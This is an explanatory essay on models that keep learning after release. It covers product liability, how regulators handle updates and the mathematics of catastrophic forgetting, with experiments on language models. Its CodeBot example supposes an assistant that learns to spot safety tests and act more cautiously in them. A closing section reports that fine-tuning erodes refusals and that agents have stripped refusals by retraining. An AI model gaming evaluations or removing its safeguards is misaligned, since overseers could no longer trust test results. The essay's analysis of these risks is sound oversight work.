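Manufacturers can generally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within their control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. For example, if a robot lawnmower learns a quicker route and begins to cross a path where children play, its manufacturer could not escape liability merely by proving that the mower was safe when it left the factory.

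Continuous learning can also count as a substantial modification. If it does, the law treats the product as newly placed on the market on the date of the modification, and injured people generally have ten years from that date to bring a claim. An owner who ignores a safety update may weaken their own case, since installing it was outside the manufacturer's control.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A person could not claim compensation under it merely because an assistant became less helpful after an update. Someone who suffered serious psychological harm after a chatbot encouraged a delusion might have a claim, but would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In some cases, the rules ease that burden of proof.

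### Do safety tests expire when a model learns?

The approvals described above mostly concern models that stay fixed between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that tests of a fixed model lose their value once the model starts learning continuously. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that passes its tests before release and then learns from its users for six months.

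During this time CodeBot might learn hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might also become less willing to refuse. Many users who object to a refusal have a good reason for asking and are satisfied if CodeBot gives in, but so is a criminal, so training on satisfaction alone can't distinguish between them. CodeBot might also learn to recognise safety tests by their style and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere. In each case, the original test report would no longer describe the model in use. Further training can also weaken the safety training a model received before release.

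According to the Initiative, constantly testing the model would not entirely solve the problem, because the model might learn from the tests how to pass them. An operator could reduce this risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data, but would still need new tests as old ones became familiar.

However, the essay overstates how far current governance assumes a clear line between development and use. The FDA's change plans and Article 43 of the AI Act both allow an authority or provider to assess a process of change in advance. Fibresolve's plan required the maker to test the retrained model against the same targets, rather than rely on the original test results.

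This works for Fibresolve because a medical device has a narrow purpose and a measurable result. Its maker can compare a new version's results with a list of patients' confirmed diagnoses to see whether it detects more cases or fewer. CodeBot answers a wide range of requests, and no single figure measures whether it has become more dangerous. The FDA also expects a maker to test changes against fixed criteria, but nobody tests CodeBot's changes before they reach users. Cursor's five-hour loop is closer to a change plan because the company tests each checkpoint before release, although it chooses the tests itself and can change them without outside approval.

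One remedy the Initiative proposes is a limit on how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding the limit would automatically trigger new tests. Afdideh and colleagues built a system that shows how such limits might work for a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The first version of the model had a sensitivity of 0.723. The system rejected any new version with a sensitivity below 0.65, and sent others to clinicians for review if they scored below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the first version. When the researchers added misleading data from another hospital, sensitivity fell to 0.702, well above the 0.65 minimum, but the loss of 0.021 triggered a review. When they deliberately corrupted a large batch of data, sensitivity fell to 0.428 and the system rejected the model.

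The same system also measured whether new patients differed from those in the original data. With samples of at least 500 patients, it detected every sample from a different hospital and raised no false alarms for the original one. The result is encouraging for a narrow task, though the researchers chose the thresholds for illustration. The measure also cannot detect a change in how symptoms relate to disease if the symptoms look the same. For CodeBot, the harder problem would be choosing what to measure, because a small change in the weights could alter how it responds to one dangerous request, while a large one might only change its tone.

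The Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a model has learned from use. Regulated industries already keep similar records. The FDA requires makers to document changes to a device, and Regulation 156 requires records of each vehicle update. These records are manageable when a company releases a few versions a year. A model that learned from millions of conversations would produce a vast log, and knowing which conversations it trained on would not reveal what it had learned from them. The log would be most useful after an incident, when investigators could look for when the model's behaviour changed and restore an earlier checkpoint.

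Another suggestion is to separate stable components, which would preserve safe behaviour, from others that can learn. Samsung's hearing aid is a simple example, since the owner's settings can vary but the legal limit on maximum output still applies. This separation is harder in a language model. If only an adapter could learn, the frozen base weights would keep what the model had learned about refusing dangerous requests, but the adapter could override it. A separate filter that the learning process could not change would offer firmer protection, provided it recognised the dangerous answers.

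The Initiative's most demanding proposal is continuous certification, under which regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Medical regulation is still far from this. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis of 943 adverse events involving AI devices, which found that the FDA's reporting system could not capture a gradual decline in accuracy because such a decline does not count as an adverse event. A hospital can report that a device missed a tumour, but not that it now misses slightly more tumours than it did last year.

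## Theory: why training on new data erases old abilities

Training a model on new data can make it miss tumours it used to find. Researchers have studied this loss, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. A model with two weights is enough to show how it happens.

### The addition experiment

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. They first trained it on the 17 "ones" sums (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the "twos", such as 2 + 5 and 7 + 2, and kept testing it on the ones. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the ones fell from 100 to 20 per cent. The score was 1 per cent after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth.

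Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks, but they tended to describe the effect as mild. People also forget, but more slowly. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They lost the first pairs gradually, whereas a network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar task lost its first pairs abruptly.

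Training on new data erases old abilities because a network uses the same weights for everything it has learned. A table with a separate cell for each sum would keep its answer to 1 + 4 while someone filled in 2 + 5, but it could not answer a sum that nobody had entered. A network can often answer new questions because its weights are shared, but this also means that a change made for one question affects the answers to others. Researchers call the tension between keeping old abilities (stability) and acquiring new ones (plasticity) the stability–plasticity problem. A frozen model is completely stable, but its weights can't learn anything new.

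A network that gives wrong answers to old questions may still retain some of what it learned. French describes networks that failed every old question but relearned the answers much faster than they had first learned them. Other networks showed no such advantage.

### Two weights, two tasks

Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1. The old task has one example, the input (1, 1) with a target of 2, and the model gets it right. The new task is the input (1, 0) with a target of 3, for which the model predicts 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the loss on the new task is:

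L_new = ½(w₁ − 3)²

This formula includes neither the old task nor w₂, so gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged. At (3, 1), the new prediction is correct, but the old one has risen from 2 to 4. Training has still worked as intended, because the loss, which excludes the error on the old task, is now zero.

The weights (3, −1) would have solved both tasks, because 3 − 1 = 2. But every pair of weights with w₁ = 3 has zero loss on the new task, so the new data doesn't favour any particular value of w₂. In linear models like this one, plain gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting point, as Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) explain in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* The solution (3, 1) is 2 units from the starting point (1, 1), while (3, −1) is about 2.8 units away.

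How much the model forgets depends on the angle between the old and new inputs. Evron and colleagues prove that, for two tasks that share a solution, a linear model is guaranteed to forget nothing only if the tasks' inputs point in the same direction or are at right angles. Training on (1, −1), which is at right angles to the old input (1, 1), raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other, so their sum stays at 2 and the old prediction doesn't change. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart, the angle that causes the most forgetting when a model trains on each task once.

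Returning to the old task reduces forgetting. If training went back to it and then repeated the new one, the weights would reach (3, 0), and the old prediction would be wrong by 1 instead of 2. Each further cycle would halve the error. For any set of tasks with a shared solution, forgetting eventually shrinks towards zero if the tasks keep recurring in a cycle or at random. When each task appears only once, a model can forget almost everything over a long sequence.

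### Elastic weight consolidation

If the trouble is that the loss leaves out the old task, one remedy is to add a term that stands in for it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), then at DeepMind, did this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

The added term pulls each weight towards its old value, like a spring. Fᵢ sets the stiffness of each spring according to how important that weight was to the old task, and λ scales the stiffness of all the springs.

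In the example, with an importance of 1 for each weight and a strength of 1, the loss becomes:

½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

It is lowest where (w₁ − 3) + (w₁ − 1) = 0, so w₁ stops at 2, and w₂ stays at 1. At (2, 1) the model predicts 2 instead of 3 for the new task and 3 instead of 2 for the old task, an error of 1 on each.

Changing the penalty's strength, λ, would not solve the problem. With λ = 3, the new prediction is wrong by 1.5 and the old one by 0.5, and for every λ the two errors add up to 2. The same trade-off appears in *GAIN* (2026), which applied EWC to an adapter for GPT-2 Large, an older language model. With a weak penalty, error on the new material fell by 24.1 per cent and forgetting was 3.3 per cent. A penalty 100 times as strong eliminated the forgetting, but error on the new material fell by only 14.7 per cent.

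EWC does better than equally stiff springs when some weights matter much less than others. If the old task had been the input (0, 1) with a target of 1, w₁ would have had an importance of 0, so EWC would have let it move to 3, while equally stiff springs would have held it at 2. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar difference in a network that learned to read handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in one way, then in another. Equally stiff springs protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly, whereas EWC let it learn the second and still do the first. In a replication, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though it made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

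On ten Atari games, each worth at most one point, plain training never reached a total of one point. EWC learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. This may be partly because it underestimated the importance of some weights, as adding noise to weights it had rated unimportant still harmed play.

### How to measure importance

EWC takes its importance scores from a quantity called the Fisher information:

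Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here x is an input from the old data and y is an answer drawn from the model's own probabilities. A weight's score is high if a small change in the weight would noticeably change those probabilities. In the two-weight example, if answers scatter around the prediction with a typical error of 1, each weight's score is the square of its input, which is 1 for both weights.

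Many programs save time by using the correct answer from the training data for y. This shortcut fails completely in the example because the old model's answer is exactly right. The gradient is therefore zero, both scores are zero, and training with EWC ends at (3, 1), just as it would without EWC. The shortcut gives the least protection to the examples that a model has learned best, a flaw that Wiest (2026) analyses in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*. Wiest's correction removes the effect of the error's size, and it raised accuracy on one image test by 2 percentage points. It still doesn't protect an example with an error of exactly zero, but real models rarely fit anything that perfectly.

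In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared several ways of computing the scores. A network learned to classify small photographs in five stages. Its final accuracy was 69.5 per cent without EWC, 83.3 per cent with the shortcut and 84.9 per cent with the exact calculation. The shortcut therefore gave most of the benefit. But the best value of λ differed between methods, in one test by orders of magnitude, so a value copied from another paper may be badly wrong.

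### Weights that can compensate for each other

Even exact scores leave EWC at (2, 1), because a separate score for each weight omits how the weights interact. The old prediction depends on the sum of w₁ and w₂, so a rise in one is harmless if the other falls by the same amount. The full importance matrix records this. For the old input (1, 1) it is:

F = [1 1; 1 1]

The entries on the diagonal, top left and bottom right, are the two scores that EWC uses. The other two record the interaction. With the full matrix, the penalty becomes:

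½[(w₁ − 1)² + 2(w₁ − 1)(w₂ − 1) + (w₂ − 1)²] = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

This is exactly the loss on the old task. Adding it to the new loss gives a total that is zero at (3, −1), whatever the strength.

In a real network, the match is only approximate and holds only near the old weights. The matrix is also enormous because it has an entry for every pair of weights. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) put it at several terabytes for networks with millions of weights, and for a phone model with 3 billion weights it would have 9 billion billion entries. Their paper, *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximates the matrix by keeping interactions within each layer, ignoring those between layers, and storing each layer's part as two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns, these tables hold about 34 million numbers, compared with 280 trillion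 in that layer's full matrix.

After 50 shuffled-digit tasks in sequence, this method averaged over 90 per cent accuracy, almost matching a network trained on all the data together. When they used separate scores alone, Ritter and colleagues could not find a strength that worked well for both the first and latest tasks.

Plain EWC needs far fewer resources, but it still stores three numbers per weight: the current value, the old value and the importance. At two bytes each, a model with 3 billion weights would need 12 GB on top of its own 6 GB, more than an iPhone 17 Pro can hold in memory. A variant described in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) keeps the total from growing with each task by adding all the importance scores into one running record. Someone still has to decide when one task ends and the next begins, which is awkward for an assistant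 whose users often change the subject.

### Replaying old examples

Replay, also known as rehearsal, keeps some old examples and mixes them with the new ones. In the two-weight model, the loss is then:

½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

Both terms are zero at (3, −1), so training finds the solution to both tasks. The full importance matrix produced the same formula, but replay gets it from one stored example. Replay also remains accurate however far the weights move, because training recalculates the old loss at every step.

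Replay requires the developer to keep old examples and train on them again. If half of each batch is old material, training on the same amount of new material takes about twice as much computing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the store of examples would have to grow with the number of tasks. In a consumer product, the examples may also be people's messages, and a company that promises to delete chats on request would have to remove them from the store. Replay suits a company that retrains on its own servers and still has its training data, but a phone has no room for the trillions of tokens its language model was trained on.

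In 1995 the psychologist Anthony Robins proposed a way to rehearse without the original data. He fed random inputs to the old network, recorded its outputs and mixed these pairs with the new examples. French reports that this greatly reduced forgetting, though less than rehearsing real examples did. The result depends on which inputs are used. In the two-weight model, the input (2, 2) gives an old output of 4, and rehearsing that pair moves the weights to (3, −1). The input (0, 1) gives an old output of 1. Rehearsing that pair only keeps w₂ at 1, so the weights end at (3, 1), as they would without rehearsal.

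### Copying the old model's answers

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016), by Li and Hoiem, uses it to protect old abilities without any old data. The method first runs the old model on the new task's inputs and records its outputs. It then trains the new model to give the correct answers for the new task while reproducing the recorded outputs for the old tasks.

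In the example, the old model's answer to the new input (1, 0) is 1. If training gives equal weight to that answer and the target of 3, w₁ settles at 2 and w₂ stays at 1, the same result as EWC. Li and Hoiem avoid this conflict by giving each task its own output. Their method still works only if the new inputs resemble the old ones, as *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) also points out. In the example, adding an unlabelled input such as (1, 1) would have been enough. With the old model's answer of 2 as the target for that input, training would have reached (3, −1). Distillation requires either a copy of the old model or its recorded answers, and one extra run of the old model for each example.

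With language models, developers often keep the new model's probabilities close to the old one's. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_new log(p_new / p_old)

The sum covers every possible next token. For the single training step on "The dog chased" worked out earlier, it is about 0.05. A developer can add this number to the loss as a penalty. The drawbacks resemble those of distillation, and the penalty again protects the model's behaviour only on the kinds of prompt for which the program measures the distance.

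Another way to keep a model close to the original is to give its weights less to learn. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues put details of the current task into an automatically improved prompt and train the weights more gently. Their models were up to 70 per cent closer to the original in KL divergence than models trained by reinforcement learning alone, forgot less and learned the next task better. Because the prompt changed too, the comparison doesn't prove that closeness alone reduced the forgetting. The prompt also takes up space in every request.

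### Keeping the changes apart

A separate adapter for each task avoids the conflict. The base weights stay at (1, 1), and an adapter adds (2, 0) only when the input belongs to the new task, so both answers are correct. Each adapter is small, but every new task needs another one, and the software has to choose the right one for each request. Sharing one small adapter across tasks does not give the same protection. When *GAIN* trained a single adapter on one subject after another without any penalty, forgetting was 11.7 per cent. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) therefore combines adapters with EWC.

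Sparse updating changes only a few weights at a time, in the hope that the old tasks rely on other weights. It needs little extra memory beyond a record of which weights may change. But in the two-weight example, plain training already changes only w₁, and it still ruins the old answer because the old task uses w₁ too. French proposed reducing this overlap by training networks so that only a few internal units respond to each input. This reduced forgetting, but such networks were worse at handling new examples.

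| Method | Final weights in the example | What it must store | Extra computing | Old user data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | (3, 1) | Nothing | None | No |
| EWC | (2, 1) | Two more numbers per weight | A pass over old data after each task | No, once it has the scores |
| Full importance matrix | (3, −1) | A number for every pair of weights | Impractical for large models | No, once it has the matrix |
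| Replay | (3, −1) | Old examples | Training on them again | Yes, if users supplied them |
| Distillation on new inputs | (2, 1) | The old model or its answers | A run of the old model per example | No |
| KL penalty | Depends on the inputs | Usually the old model | A run of the old model per example | Only if the prompts come from users |
| Separate adapters | (1, 1) for old inputs, (3, 1) for new | One adapter per task | Choosing an adapter | No |
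| Sparse updating | (3, 1) | A list of weights to change | Choosing the weights | No |

### From two weights to billions

For linear models, we can calculate whether one set of weights solves both tasks. Such weights exist if the equations don't contradict each other. If the new task had been the input (1, 1) with a target of 3, no weights could have satisfied both tasks, whatever the training method. Sometimes the maker wants the new answer to replace the old one, because the old one is out of date.

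A model with many more weights than it needs is likely to have a joint solution, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues relied on this when they expected to find one near the old weights. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2025) proves that, for two tasks of a particular kind, enough spare weights keep the error on the first task low even under plain training. The number of spare weights also changes how task similarity affects forgetting, according to *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024). When a model has many spare weights, moderately similar tasks cause the most forgetting, but when it has barely enough weights to fit the data, forgetting falls steadily as the tasks become more alike.

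It is hard to say which description fits large language models, because they have billions of weights but have also learned from trillions of tokens. The proofs carry over to deep networks only where these behave almost like linear models. Elsewhere, a small change in the weights can have a large effect, and French uses the term "weight cliffs" for places where such a change wipes out earlier learning. Theory therefore can't predict how much a particular assistant will lose in its next update, and experimenters have to measure forgetting directly. McCloskey and Cohen could check all 17 of their old sums, but nobody has a complete list of what a chat assistant could do before it was retrained, so experimenters can measure forgetting only in the abilities they think to test.

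## Experiments: forgetting in language models

One way to measure forgetting precisely is to teach a model a short list of invented facts and test it on every one. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, mainly with Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. One of their facts was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Before training, the model answered only 4 per cent of questions about such facts correctly, so guessing could not explain a much higher score later.

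### Twenty facts, one at a time

The researchers trained an adapter on one fact, merged it into the model's weights and did the same with the next fact. After the twentieth fact, they asked the model about the first nineteen. It answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly when every fact had appeared in training as the same sentence in two fixed formats, and 46 per cent when every fact had appeared in 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions with answers and practical consequences. A repeat with other invented facts gave 3 and 37 per cent.

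These scores come from strict marking. One question asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A reply that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C repeats the fact but doesn't answer the question, so it scored zero. Models that had just learned a fact from a repeated sentence often replied like this. Accepting such replies raised their scores by 26 to 28 percentage points, compared with only 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples.

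Putting the fact in the prompt worked better than either kind of training. On questions that required the model to apply a fact or combine it with other knowledge, the model trained on varied examples scored about 46 per cent from its weights alone. It scored 77 per cent when the prompt also contained the fact. (The original model reached 91 per cent with the fact in its prompt, but under the generous marking, so that figure isn't comparable.)

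The training also damaged unrelated abilities. After the model had learned 20 facts from varied examples, its score on a 100-question test of maths, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81 to 62 per cent. It also became worse at using a new fact supplied in the prompt, scoring 74 per cent, down from 83. An assistant that stored its owner's details this way might correctly answer fewer than half of the questions about them and get worse at other tasks. Storing those details as 20 short notes would take up a few lines of its prompt.

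To find out why some facts survived, O'Neill and colleagues taught the original model one of 24 facts, followed by the same ten facts each time. The examples used to teach the first fact made no clear difference to how well the model retained it. The model correctly answered 8 to 9 per cent of questions about the first fact when the later facts came as repeated sentences, and 44 to 48 per cent when they came as varied examples. Some of this difference may be due to the size of the updates, which the researchers did not control for. Training on one repeated sentence moves the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples.

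Forgotten facts often left traces. When a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact had typically kept 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained in training. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later. For example, an assistant that learned Margaret's nickname and then her dentist's name might greet her by the dentist's name.

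### Personalising laptop-sized models

In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three models small enough for a laptop, each with about a billion weights or fewer, on three tasks in sequence. The models were trained first to classify central banks' statements on interest rates, then to answer school science questions, and then to solve arithmetic problems. Each task had 500 training examples, and all the training updated a single adapter.

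| Model | Average accuracy on the three tasks, before and after all training | Arithmetic accuracy, just before and after arithmetic training | Final drift from the original model (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40%, then 32% | 34%, then 14% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43%, then 49% | 44%, then 24% | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38%, then 59% | 49%, then 38% | 3.3 |

Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to skip the working that had previously helped them, although the researchers did not test this. Gemma also lost much of what it had just learned. By the end, its accuracy on the two earlier tasks was on average 19 points lower than immediately after it had trained on each. Llama's accuracy fell by 5 points and Qwen's rose by 3.

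Personalisation made Llama worse at arithmetic but raised its average over the three tasks by about 6 points (the starting averages in the table are calculated from the reported gains). Paula and colleagues conclude that it left both Gemma and Llama worse than they started, but whether the update was worthwhile for a Llama user would depend on how much arithmetic that person needed.

The researchers also measured how far each model's predictions drifted from the original on a fixed set of questions. When arithmetic came last, models that had drifted further were clearly less accurate (correlation −0.85). With the tasks in reverse order, the correlation was only −0.29, which could easily be chance. A laptop could run this check after every update and perhaps restore an earlier checkpoint, but these results don't establish how much drift should trigger a restore.

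### New skills, changed facts and slow trends

A method that adds skills well may be poor at correcting facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. The first test used each method to try to teach the model to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then to answer biology questions.

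GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's prompt, improved the model's finance results by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of this gain disappeared when it rewrote the prompt for biology. So rewriting stored context can also cause a kind of forgetting, although a developer could avoid this by saving the finance prompt and switching between the two. Only self-distillation, in which the model from the previous stage acted as a teacher for the next, ended with scores at least as high as at the start in all three subjects. Two methods that compress context, either into a small trained component or into temporary weight changes, were less affected by the change of subject but added little skill.

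The facts test used Wikipedia entries that changed between November 2025 and February 2026. A good method would teach the model the new facts and leave its other knowledge intact. In the first version of the test, self-distillation appeared to damage that other knowledge, halving the score on unchanged facts from 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA taught the model the most new facts, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

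Many of the Wikipedia changes, however, were only changes in wording or format. The researchers removed these, wrote new questions and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. In this version, the damage to unchanged facts largely disappeared, but the model also lost most of its gains on the new facts. Self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning neither taught the new facts nor harmed the old ones. Two methods that train on the model's own scored answers, GRPO and SDPO, did somewhat better. With these methods, the model scored about 0.22 on the last month's changes, compared with 0.17 before training. The first version had exaggerated the forgetting, and the cleaner one suggests that teaching an 8-billion-weight model a changed fact at all was harder than preventing it from forgetting others.

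GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did badly in a third test, where the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. Share prices are mostly noise, so GRPO often rewarded lucky guesses. Self-distillation made more conservative changes to the model, whose accuracy on reports from later years rose to about 62 per cent. There were only 50 test reports for each year, so this is weak evidence that the model had found a lasting pattern.

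The last test was closer to everyday use: agents did linked tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A written playbook of lessons raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step sequences from 32 to 47 per cent. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40 per cent. Because the models differed, these figures don't show which approach is better. Neither model handled long sequences well, and the fine-tuned one completed only 7 per cent of those with ten steps.

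### What stored context achieves without training

The agent in *Learning on the Job* handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers, each four times. With access to the bank's policy documents but no memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts. Its success rate was 10 per cent when it could save lessons but was told only whether it had succeeded, and 17 per cent when it was also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 25 to 40 per cent with such corrections.

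With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 requests on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. But after it solved a request, it solved the same one next time in only 65 per cent of cases, even though its weights were the same. The agent has to find the right rule in its memory and recognise that it applies, and either step can fail.

Written rules also work with more than one model. Mistral Large succeeded in 29 per cent of attempts with the rules Sonnet 5 had saved, more than with its own. Sonnet 5 improved from 25 to 31 per cent with Mistral's rules. An adapter can't be transferred between models like this. A product that stores what it learns as text can therefore keep much of it when the maker releases a new model.

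These results probably overstate the benefit of stored context. The Memory Company tested its own memory system, ran each condition only once and gave the agent perfectly reliable feedback. Most importantly, the test repeated the same requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, tested memory systems on new requests and got the opposite result. Qwen3-8B averaged 49.2 points without memory and between 43.0 and 47.5 with four different memory systems. A rule about a bank request is useful when that request recurs, but notes about old conversations may distract a model from a new one. A personal assistant faces both situations, since its owner's name stays the same while the questions change.

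Li and colleagues propose training on only part of what users write. Their method separates corrections that any good answer would need from optional preferences and unrelated remarks. It trains one adapter on the corrections and another to decide when a preference applies. This raised Qwen3-8B's average to 55.9. However, the feedback came from a simulated user and was fully usable for 97 per cent of tasks, compared with only 50 per cent of real conversations. Using the method to train a 14-billion-weight model on real conversations raised its win rate against the logged answers by about one percentage point.

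### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested older abilities such as coding, general knowledge and following instructions. Reinforcement learning left these abilities almost unchanged as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning achieved similar results on the new task but weakened older abilities, most sharply when the new task was maths.

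Their explanation is that many different models can solve the same task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and both B and C are correct. Reinforcement learning rewards B and C equally. Since the model already writes B three times as often as C, it should end with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its KL divergence from the original model is then:

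0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92

If the answers supplied for supervised fine-tuning are all C, the model learns to answer C every time. Its KL divergence from the original model is then ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Both models are now always correct, but the one trained with supervised fine-tuning has moved much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution closest to the original model.

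In a small image network, a curve based on the version of KL divergence described above accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Reversing the roles of the old and new models in the formula raised this to 96 per cent. In the language models, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent. The size of the weight changes was a much poorer predictor. Even with each change weighted by the importance score that elastic weight consolidation uses, it accounted for only 58 per cent in the image network. A method that protects important weights may therefore still let the model's behaviour change.

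For the image network, the researchers could calculate which correct answers were closest to the original model's behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning itself was not essential to limiting forgetting. Developers rarely know the closest correct answers for a language model, but training on answers the model has written is a convenient way to stay near them.

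O'Neill and colleagues' results seem to contradict this one. In their twenty-fact test, supervised fine-tuning on varied examples retained 46 per cent, while distillation on the model's own current answers retained 27 to 31 per cent. Using the model's own answers did help, though, since distillation on a teacher's fixed answers retained only 13 per cent. The two experiments also measured different losses. Shenfeld and colleagues tested skills the model had before the experiment, while O'Neill and colleagues tested invented facts that mostly conflicted with its earlier knowledge. Staying close to the original model protects old skills but can make a new fact harder to establish. That would fit the Wikipedia test, in which self-distillation preserved old facts but taught almost no new ones.

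### Remedies that change less of the model

Another way to limit forgetting is to store new facts in weights that old abilities rarely use. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) built a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots in one of its layers. Each word the model processes uses only a few of these slots. To train the model on a new fact, they changed the 500 slots that the fact used most heavily compared with ordinary text, and froze everything else.

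After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, its score on a separate set of general questions had fallen by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent with an ordinary adapter and 89 per cent when training changed all the weights. The choice of slots mattered, because training every slot that a new fact used still caused severe forgetting. Some of those slots were also used for general tasks, such as handling grammar. The same overlap made sparse updating fail in the two-weight example.

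The main obstacle for product makers is that existing models lack memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding them after a model's main training, and reports rapid learning with minimal forgetting. In the same tests, fully fine-tuned models learned little and their mathematical reasoning was severely damaged.

Fast-Slow Training, which Tiwari and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains both a model's prompt and its weights. Its largest measured benefit was in learning later tasks. In one test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on code prediction after it had learned to check factual claims. In 200 training steps, reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy from 18.5 to at most 21.1 per cent, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8 per cent.

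A second test measured how well the weights could still learn without the help of a better prompt. Tiwari and colleagues trained models on maths, using either reinforcement learning alone or Fast-Slow Training, then trained them all to check claims using ordinary reinforcement learning. The score of the model trained only with reinforcement learning fell to nearly zero within 40 steps and never recovered. The Fast-Slow Training model learned almost as well as a model with no maths training. When the first stage used physics instead of maths, the gap between the two methods was much smaller, at 24.2 to 19.9 per cent.

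This result is compatible with *RL's Razor*, where reinforcement learning did little harm. Shenfeld and colleagues tested what a model still knew after one new task, while Tiwari and colleagues tested whether it could learn another. A model can keep its old skills and still respond poorly to further training, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. For a maker that retrains the same model repeatedly, this could be as serious a problem as forgetting.

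### Losing refusals by accident

A chat assistant's maker trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can erase this habit like any other. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, with no harmful content intended. The share of dangerous test requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in a clearly harmful way rose from about 6 to about 32 per cent after training on one such collection. Llama 2 Chat started close to zero and rose to about 16 per cent. Deliberate attacks had a larger effect and needed only a handful of examples. (Agents have also removed a model's refusals by retraining it, but that is different from losing them as a side effect.)

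One likely reason for the loss of refusals is that instruction collections consist almost entirely of helpful answers, so training on them reinforces complying but rarely refusing. Mixing refusals into the training data, a form of replay, reduced the loss in the 2023 experiments but did not reliably eliminate it.

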